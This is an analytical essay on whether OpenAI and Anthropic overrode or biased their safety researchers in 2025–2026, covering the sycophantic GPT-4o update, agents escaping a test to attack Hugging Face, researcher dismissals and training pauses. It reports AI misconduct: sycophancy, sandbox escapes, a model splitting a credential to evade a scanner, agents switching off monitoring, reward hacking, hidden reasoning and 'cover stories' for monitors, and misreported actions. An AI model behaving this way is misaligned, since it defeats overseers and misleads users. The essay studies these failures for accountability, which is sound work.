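Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to its late-March update, known internally as GG, because an older model would have been worse at maths, science and coding. But GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". In its two explanations, OpenAI described GG only as "more balanced". That was presumably true compared with the update that GG replaced, but readers could easily have concluded that the problem was over. This is mild reframing. The decision to keep GG is in some ways harder to defend than the launch, because by then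 the company knew what was wrong.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. An update that lasted five days can't explain most of these cases. The versions before and after it may have contributed to some, but a list of cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

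### Was it an override?

An article reposted in ISPR's *Perils of presence* took OpenAI's explanation as an admission that the company had overridden its expert testers. In a blog post (Willison (2025)), the software developer Simon Willison instead compared it to the report that a good engineering team writes after a system failure.

The positive results from real users and the testers' vague unease were evidence about different things, though OpenAI's defence is that a few people's unease counts for little against those results. Suppose that one update in ten is sycophantic and the rest are sound, and that users prefer the new version in 80% of trials either way, because they like both better answers and flattery. Testers say that something feels off about 20% of the sound updates and 60% of the sycophantic ones.

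| Evidence | If the update is sound | If it is sycophantic | Likelihood ratio for sycophancy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Users prefer it | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| Testers say it feels off | 20% | 60% | 3 |

The user trial has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence about sycophancy. The testers' unease raises the odds of sycophancy from 1:9 to 1:3, which is a 25% chance. With these numbers the update is still probably fine, and a company that can reverse an update in a day might reasonably take the risk. But a 25% chance is also a good reason to wait a few days and find out what was bothering the testers. A simple check would have been enough, since users noticed the flattery at once.

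The real figures could be less favourable to the testers. OpenAI doesn't say how often the testers felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. If they always found something to dislike, OpenAI could learn very little from their unease, and the warning only looks important in hindsight.

OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. One member said the update felt off, and the team thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy internally but left it out of its formal feedback.

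If OpenAI's account is right, this was mostly poor judgement about ambiguous evidence, but if the employees' account is right, people whose job was to assess the model's personality had correctly identified the fault and leaders launched anyway, which is decision capture. I find the employees' account more convincing, partly because OpenAI admits that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". It was a mild case, though, because the company withdrew the update within days and chose to disclose that its testers had been uneasy.

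### Limits set before the testing starts

Both launches show why findings capture and decision capture can be hard to separate. When managers set a deadline or choose which tests a model must pass, their decision also affects what researchers can find, even if nobody changes a report afterwards. In the risk assessments discussed earlier, the people scoring the tests had room for judgement, whereas here managers had limited the results before scoring began.

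OpenAI already knew about sycophancy when its managers set the limits, so leaving it out of the tests was not an ordinary oversight. A researcher had described the risk in 2021, Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI had written in its own guidelines that ChatGPT should avoid it. Employees told the New York Times that OpenAI was already working on such tests. The company had been slow to measure the problem, perhaps because it was more interested in measuring whether people came back.

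In May 2024, OpenAI's managers knew that the safety staff wanted more time to test GPT-4o. An accurate report that testing is unfinished is also a research finding, although it concerns the tests and not the model. A company that receives such a report and then tells the public it has tested the model thoroughly has overridden its researchers. OpenAI's case is less clear-cut because the same staff also gave a preliminary opinion that the model was safe.

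### The new launch rules

After the 2025 update, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It promised to do so based on testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and said it would announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

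These rules address what went wrong in April 2025. They don't guarantee testers a minimum amount of time, so they would have done little for the staff who had nine days in May 2024. It is also difficult for outsiders to check whether OpenAI keeps its promise to act on testers' impressions, because the public wouldn't normally hear about an update OpenAI had blocked. OpenAI did hold back models in 2026, but over much more serious dangers than flattery.

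The commercial pressure has also continued. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less likely to validate whatever users said, and some users complained that it was cold. Two months later Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. According to four employees, his message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

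## OpenAI's security warnings and dismissals in 2026

In 2026, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. This was much more specific than the concern testers had raised about the April 2025 update, which was little more than that it felt off. After the employees' warning, AI agents escaped from a test and attacked another company. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the attack. The handling of the warning looks like decision capture, but the reasons for the dismissals are still in dispute.

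The attack happened in July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models were running as agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction. About 700 agents spent roughly two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents got into five customer datasets, and Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and paused some of its training afterward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

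### The emails to executives

Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in the New York Times on 29 September that the two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*). Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to the full article, reprinted by DT Next.

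The newspaper saw the employees' messages but paraphrased them and didn't give their exact dates. The claim that no new security measures followed comes from workers who spoke anonymously and without permission. The Times discloses in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company took security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and recognised "a need to move faster". He didn't deny the exchange in the reply that the newspaper printed.

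If the report is right, executives received a recorded warning and did the opposite of what it advised, which is one of the signatures of decision capture. They reportedly answered the two employees by citing the schedule, which has no bearing on whether the monitoring was adequate. When OpenAI launched the sycophantic update, by contrast, it could at least point to a successful user trial. If the executives had said that the test environment was secure enough without more monitoring, this might have been an honest disagreement about the evidence. The article doesn't print the whole exchange, so they may also have given technical reasons.

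### Was the warning accurate?

The attack alone doesn't prove that the warning was sound. The employees were describing a fault they thought already existed, so if it did exist, they were right whether or not an attack followed.

Later evidence suggests that the fault was real. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A review of its records then found other cases of unauthorised internet access that it hadn't noticed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI also replayed the attack to its new monitoring system, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The replay is the weakest evidence of the three, because OpenAI built the system after the attack and knew what to look for, and because a system that constantly raised false alarms would also have flagged the attack.

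Two employees told the Times that staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company had dismissed them or acted too slowly. Staff may have kept reporting the same real fault, or executives may have heard so many complaints that they could no longer tell which ones mattered. It would help to know how many similar warnings proved unfounded, since executives who hear one every week can't stop work for all of them, but nobody outside OpenAI has that count.

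OpenAI acknowledged to Californian investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, Xinhua reports. That number makes it more likely that the warning about poor monitoring identified a real fault. But some of the incidents may have happened after the emails, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

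OpenAI also received warnings from outside security researchers, and more is known about how it handled those. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit group, reported a flaw that could expose a user's entire chat history on a compromised device. The report stalled until one of the group's analysts contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. OpenAI then fixed the flaw.

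Both warnings were sound, and OpenAI responded badly at first, then well. This is consistent with what the employees described, but the sample is biased because researchers whose reports turn out to be wrong have little reason to tell a newspaper about them.

### What OpenAI knew before the attack

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Of the two, only ignoring the signs would be decision capture.

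The emails could explain how OpenAI missed the escapes. If executives turned down a request for better monitoring, staff wouldn't have had the information to report them. Overriding one accurate warning would then have prevented later ones, as with the legal advice at Brown & Williamson.

According to the complaint, OpenAI also assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. If it did so after executives had read the emails, its public statements contradicted an internal document, which is a second signature of decision capture. This wouldn't be independent evidence, though, because both signatures depend on the same emails.

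OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents it acknowledged to investigators, leaving at least 53 undisclosed. The company may have suppressed these, but it may also have still been reviewing some of them or have left out trivial ones. The complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

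Pusateri replied that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). Google, Meta and Anthropic have indeed disclosed that their own models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge, so better monitoring at OpenAI might not have prevented the attack. But this doesn't excuse the answer executives reportedly gave, and the escapes at other companies made the employees' concern more reasonable. No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

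Congress had been asking about the attack since the summer. On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, dated 31 August, hadn't mentioned the employees' warnings. Their source for the warnings was the Times, so their letter doesn't corroborate the story. But if the story is accurate, OpenAI left a relevant fact out of its answer to lawmakers who were investigating the attack.

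### Three researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. No published account identifies any of them as an author of the emailed warnings, so the dismissals and the emails are separate pieces of evidence.

All three had worked on whether people can monitor an AI model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Korbak had investigated why OpenAI's newest models, known as Astra, had become harder to monitor this way. He was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni helped with that investigation and was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models with reasoning that people can't read. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured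 arguments that a system is safe. She had also campaigned for slower AI development, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition calling for it.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking information to The Information, a technology news site. The site had reported on 1 September that a technique used in Astra made the model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. The three wrote that the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to cooperate. Korbak said he had tried to follow the rules for working with METR while OpenAI was still developing them. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed.

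Wang, by contrast, had been given access to an executive's email by OpenAI for recruiting. She wrote that she had asked the company to remove the access, that the IT department had failed to, and that she had then accidentally opened a sensitive message. She told the executive within minutes.

The letter is less critical of OpenAI than its title suggests. It praises the company's past culture, in which staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and it doesn't name any finding that executives suppressed. It asks OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to write clear rules for talking to outside safety groups.

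### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI answered the next day. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, it said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It referred to a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter covered, but didn't say what it was. It also said that the dismissals weren't about raising concerns and that it tolerates mistakes made in good faith. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct.

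The Wall Street Journal reported more about the investigation on 22 October, in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit safety group. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

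Korbak had a work-related reason to talk to Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help examine the records of the attack. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal for an industry agreement with Greenblatt. Greenblatt denied passing confidential information to The Information.

| Issue | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Balesni says they put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests | They broke rules on sensitive information |
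| Sharing secrets | They never gave confidential information to outsiders | They mishandled sensitive information |
| Signal | Korbak calls disappearing messages basic security practice | Not approved for this use, but not the only reason |
| Korbak's contact with METR | It was his job, and OpenAI told him the way he did it was the reason | Has not linked the dismissals to METR |
| Wang's email access | An accident that she reported, and the reason OpenAI gave her | The access itself wasn't the problem |
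| Explanation | Spoken only, never in writing | Further violations, which it hasn't described publicly |

The two accounts overlap more than the public argument implies. Both sides agree that at least some of the three used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, and that Wang could read an executive's email. They disagree about whether secrets changed hands, whether the rules were clear and why OpenAI chose dismissal. OpenAI's position on Wang is hard to follow without the missing details. If her access wasn't the problem, OpenAI must have objected to how she used it or to something else.

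### What outsiders can't check

Outsiders cannot yet verify what information the three shared or which written rules applied at the time. The disappearing messages make this harder, because they may have hidden a leak or contained evidence that would clear the researchers.

Outsiders also don't know how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things. The Journal reported that investigators questioned others besides these three. Suppose 20 employees had broken the information rules in similar ways, and OpenAI fired three of them without regard to their opinions. If only 5 of the 20 were outspoken about safety, the chance that all three would be outspoken is (5/20) × (4/19) × (3/18), or about 0.9%, so the pattern would be strong evidence that OpenAI had targeted its critics. If 15 of the 20 were outspoken, the chance is about 40%, and the pattern would be very weak evidence of targeting.

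The second situation is plausible. People who work closely with outside safety groups are probably more likely than their colleagues to criticise the company, and they have more opportunities to break rules about talking to outsiders. So the fact that all three were critics is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems.

OpenAI's history gives the researchers some support, though it can't show what happened in 2026. In a similar dispute in April 2024, OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders. Mowshowitz argued that this record made suspicion reasonable, but accepted that a company with good grounds for a dismissal might have legal or ethical reasons not to publish them.

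More evidence may come out. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to tell them by 13 November what the three had shared and with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Their party will gain the power to subpoena documents when it takes control of Congress on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). California's lawsuit could also force OpenAI to hand over internal messages about its testing, though the suit concerns the attack, not the dismissals.

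### What the dismissals would mean

If OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals aren't evidence of findings capture or decision capture. A researcher can be right about the dangers of AI and still mishandle her employer's secrets, and a company has to protect some information even from people with good intentions.

If the researchers' account is right, OpenAI punished people for arguing for safety and for working closely with auditors. That would be serious retaliation but only a loose fit for decision capture, because nobody has identified an accurate finding that the dismissals kept from the public. METR had already published its report on the attack in late August. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also publicly acknowledged the researchers' main worry, that the ability to monitor chains of thought was fragile and getting worse. The argument inside the company seems to have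 been about what to do and whom to tell.

Balesni raised a third possibility when he said that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. If so, OpenAI could sincerely believe that the three researchers broke its rules while they sincerely deny it.

### Fear of dismissal

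OpenAI's remaining employees may not know which account is true either, so the dismissals could frighten them even if the company had good reasons. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand and he has an obvious interest in the dispute, but some employees have probably become more careful.

This fear could weaken outside audits. Suppose four employees know about a serious flaw, and an auditor interviews each separately. A company without the flaw always gets a clean report.

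| Chance that each employee mentions the flaw | Chance that the auditor hears of it | Chance of a clean report despite the flaw | Likelihood ratio of a clean report |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 94% | 6% | 16 |
| 10% | 34% | 66% | 1.5 |

A clean report is 16 times as likely from a sound company as from a flawed one when employees speak freely, but only 1.5 times as likely when they are afraid, even though nobody has lied to the auditor. The real difference between the two cases could be larger, because frightened colleagues may all stay silent together. The terms for one group of outside assessors that OpenAI admitted in November add to the problem. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts them, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation (Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*).

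Fear can keep an employee quiet about a flaw she knows of without biasing her conclusions. But over time it could bias her findings if it affects what she chooses to investigate. For example, a researcher measuring how often models hide their intentions could pick tasks on which models seldom misbehave and tell herself that they are the most realistic ones. It would be findings capture if this choice made her report wrongly reassuring.

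So far there is no public evidence that this has happened at OpenAI. The company has continued to publish bad news about the subject the three researchers worked on. In early October it disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later it published research that found AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, the Associated Press reported. These publications suggest that OpenAI did not immediately ban unwelcome findings. But staff probably did much of that work before the dismissals, so the research they began afterwards will be a better test.

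## Releases stopped and safety rules rewritten in 2026

Several times in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training or held back a model because of problems their own staff had found. These decisions are the best evidence against the charge that AI companies override their researchers. Evidence for the charge includes OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissing a warning about monitoring before the July attack on Hugging Face. Decisions made after a public scandal are weaker evidence, because even a company that ignores its researchers might pause to protect its reputation. The table therefore separates decisions made before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July from later ones.

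| Timing | Company | Finding | Decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: February | Anthropic | A model was gaming its training rewards | Went back to an earlier version | Three days of training |
| Before: April | Anthropic | Faulty training tasks were outpacing the staff who fixed them | Froze changes to the tasks | About a month |
| Before: April | Anthropic | Mythos posed a cybersecurity risk | No public release | Sales to the public |
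| Before: by about June | OpenAI | A long-running model was evading security controls | Paused internal access | Not disclosed |
| After: 20 July to August | OpenAI | Agents had attacked Hugging Face | Paused some training for two weeks and the largest run until 28 August | "Great cost and delays" |
| After: 7 August | OpenAI | Astra might have Critical hacking abilities | Restricted and delayed Astra | 59% fewer chips for Astra-class models the next week |
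| After: August | Anthropic | Models had hacked real systems during tests | Paused outside hacking tests and higher-risk training | Several weeks |
| After: late September | OpenAI | An agent in training had got online | Stopped training its most capable models | Until 1 October |
| After: 28 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions | Shelved the release | Up to seven weeks |

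### Decisions before the attack

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the test's instructions were to publish them on GitHub, a public site for code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then published the results. In another case, a security scanner stopped the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later.

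Earlier models had usually given up at such obstacles, and OpenAI's existing tests hadn't covered this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of checking each one separately. It disclosed all this on 20 July but had restored limited access several weeks earlier, before the attack.

When the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test, OpenAI had already seen one of its models break out of a sandbox, but it had fixed the problem mainly where it had noticed it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had concentrated on internal use and the main training runs, and hadn't covered every case in which a model used tools.

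Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's early decisions. In February the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing reward hacking, or earning rewards without properly doing the task. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and adding excessive caveats to score better for honesty.

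By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs accidentally rewarded models for what they wrote in their chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. During the month-long freeze in April, it flagged over 10% of the tasks and reinstated them only after staff fixed them. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* notes that the company began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the same month, around the time it said it wouldn't release Mythos to the public. Product teams stopped developing most new features.

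These were expensive choices, and Anthropic made them before any scandal forced it to. But its human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated system's alerts as false alarms and left faulty tasks in training for longer than they should have. That could easily be honest error, since the reviewers were overloaded, and nothing suggests that executives told them to dismiss alerts or leave the tasks in.

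### Pauses after the attack

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for its training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra. Its safety framework required stronger safeguards for such a model during development and before release.

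Astra-class models lost 59% of their chips the following week, but other models got about 17% more, which made up for most of the loss. If "most" means more than half, the total number of chips in use fell by less than about 11%. OpenAI moved more computing power from its riskiest models to others than it took out of use. The new monitoring had a more lasting effect, using extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of whatever it monitored.

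OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed the Critical rating and said the safeguards were now good enough for a release. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Astra never went after forbidden targets in one simulated hacking test, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 56% of the time.

The UK AI Security Institute later found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in the institute's simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. The company's own test was different, so both results may be right. But only the in-house result favoured the company, as one would expect from findings capture. Executives who act on every finding will still make bad decisions if the findings are too reassuring.

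Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered its models had hacked real websites and paused some training so it had time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, though some high-risk tasks were still waiting for a manual review. In a later account of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Because executives had no warning to override, this was a failure of the research, whether through bias or an ordinary mistake.

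OpenAI paused work again after an agent in training bypassed its network restrictions on 20 September and contacted a public chatbot. The new monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but the run didn't stop for about two and a half hours. OpenAI's August rules had told staff to halt a run if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert had top priority, staff took much longer than the rules allowed. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, along with evaluations and other work in which they used tools. It resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

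### GPT-6.1 Astra

The strongest case against decision capture is OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model carried on with tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and didn't accurately report what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". She said that a model that persists with hard tasks is more useful but also more likely to exceed its authority.

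OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, a delay of about two and a half to seven weeks, depending on when in October the earlier model would have launched. In the meantime, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI was still selling, on some coding tests, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat GPT-6 Astra on a general index of ability and cost less. OpenAI had good reason to care, because it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

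After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and it kept that promise when it blocked the launch of GPT-6.1. The evidence came from the company's own tests, and executives could probably have launched the model without outsiders learning of the results, at least for a while.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to wait. It had disclosed the chatbot incident only three days before news of the shelving broke. If it had released a model known to exceed its instructions and that model had caused an accident, OpenAI's own test results would have been damning. The case is also less impressive if OpenAI accepted similar faults in GPT-6.2. Outsiders would need to compare the two models on the same tests to find out.

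### Did the findings or the publicity matter more?

Before 16 July, OpenAI and Anthropic both acted on problems that almost nobody outside the companies knew about, so publicity can't be the whole explanation for their decisions. The biggest interruptions to training came after the attack, but so did the worst findings. The attack itself revealed that OpenAI's agents could escape and that nobody had been watching them closely enough. Because the evidence and the embarrassment came at the same time, the dates alone can't show which of them led OpenAI's executives to act.

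A pause is better evidence that a company listens to its researchers if nobody outside knows about the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a public attack a company that listens pauses 95% of the time, while one that ignores its researchers pauses 80% of the time because carrying on would look terrible. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.2. If nobody outside knows about the problem, the figures might be 60% and 15%, for a ratio of 4.

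Several of the pauses were also responses to harm that had already happened. OpenAI expanded its monitoring only after the attack, despite the employees' earlier emails. This fits decision capture quite well, even though the employees eventually got much of what they asked for. The Critical rating for Astra and the tests of GPT-6.1 are better counterexamples because OpenAI acted on them before either model reached the public.

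Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have good reason to announce that they paused for safety but not that they ignored a warning. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed even their quiet decisions about training after the attack, when they needed to reassure people. The table therefore can't be used to estimate how many serious warnings the two companies received in 2026.

A few short pauses also don't guarantee longer ones. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign and argued that pacing AI development means giving a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed length. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that market pressure would help determine how long such efforts last. OpenAI's and Anthropic's training pauses overlapped in August, so neither company had to pause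 while the other kept training. OpenAI did lose ground by shelving GPT-6.1, but only for a few weeks.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Executives who don't want to stop can also change the rule that requires it. Nobody then has to override a researcher or reword her report, because her finding no longer obliges the company to act.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a pledge to stop training more capable models if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

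Under Anthropic's old policy, if its researchers concluded that the safeguards for its next model were inadequate, the company had to stop until it had fixed them. The new policy lets it continue if its rivals are close. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the general index that Mynavi News cites, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. Anthropic would have to decide for itself whether a lead like that was significant.

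The new policy relies more on openness. Anthropic publishes the risk reports that METR has reviewed and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. gu-log's critical blog post *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026) points out that the roadmap's entries are "public goals" and not commitments.

Anthropic mainly argued that if it alone paused training under such a rule, less careful companies would take the lead and the world would be no safer. It had hoped that competitors would adopt similar pledges and that governments would turn them into law. OpenAI and Google did publish safety frameworks, but neither promised to stop training, and the Trump administration pushed for less regulation. Supporters of the change inside Anthropic also thought some of the old requirements were distorting its safety work.

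The old pledge was less firm than many people believed. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned there that it might drop key commitments if its competitors didn't make similar ones. At least one employee had been pushing for the change for about a year, so it probably wasn't a reaction to a bad test result for a particular model.

Critics can reply that a promise to pause matters most when competitors are close, because that is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. If the pledge applies only when Anthropic is well ahead, it binds the company only when it has little to lose by pausing. gu-log concedes that the company's reasoning sounds pragmatic but calls it "deeply unsettling". Anthropic's defenders could answer that a pledge the company wouldn't keep under pressure is worse than none, since it gives the public false confidence.

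Both points have merit, but the change makes decision capture harder to detect. If executives had continued training under the old policy after learning that their safeguards were inadequate, they would have broken a written promise, and an employee could have proved it with one memo. Under the new policy, the same memo might show only that they thought a rival was close. No public evidence shows that executives had such a finding in February 2026, so the change isn't a known case of decision capture.

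Anthropic still paused after the pledge was gone, with a freeze in April and a pause in August. This suggests that the company's leaders sometimes put safety first without a rule requiring it, although a month-long freeze is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping indefinitely while competitors continue.

OpenAI's rules became stricter over the same period. Since August it has required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol undergo reinforcement learning or evaluations with tools. It has also required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. But unless a law prevents it, a company that tightens its own rules after a scandal can loosen them once competitors catch up.

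### Researchers and executives in November

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models.

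The sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher said models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

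OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* noted that the Axios report did not include any response from executives to the specific charge about profits. Representative Greg Casar, who had already questioned OpenAI about the July attack, said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees.

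The report is stronger evidence against findings capture than it is for decision capture. Employees of these companies have strong incentives to find their models safe, especially at Anthropic, which had just sold shares to the public. Yet many of them had reached an alarming conclusion and were arguing for it internally. This shows that people paid by an AI company can still recognize danger, though it doesn't show that all of the companies' tests are sound.

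On decision capture, the sources mostly described a fear of what executives might do next. None is reported to have named a model that executives released over researchers' objections. Inc. Russia pointed out that outsiders have no access to the models, so they cannot check the claims about them.

Executives and researchers may also disagree more about what to do than about the danger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that the leading companies agree in advance on a level of capability beyond which they would need extra safety guarantees. Sam Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. An executive may understand a warning that a model is dangerous and still override it because she expects a competitor to build the model anyway.

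In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, made a more direct allegation of reframing. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear privately (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. If they are right, the public was getting a milder version of what company leaders believed. However, the allegation concerns private fears rather than research findings, and Anthropic's leaders have also warned publicly that AI is advancing too fast.

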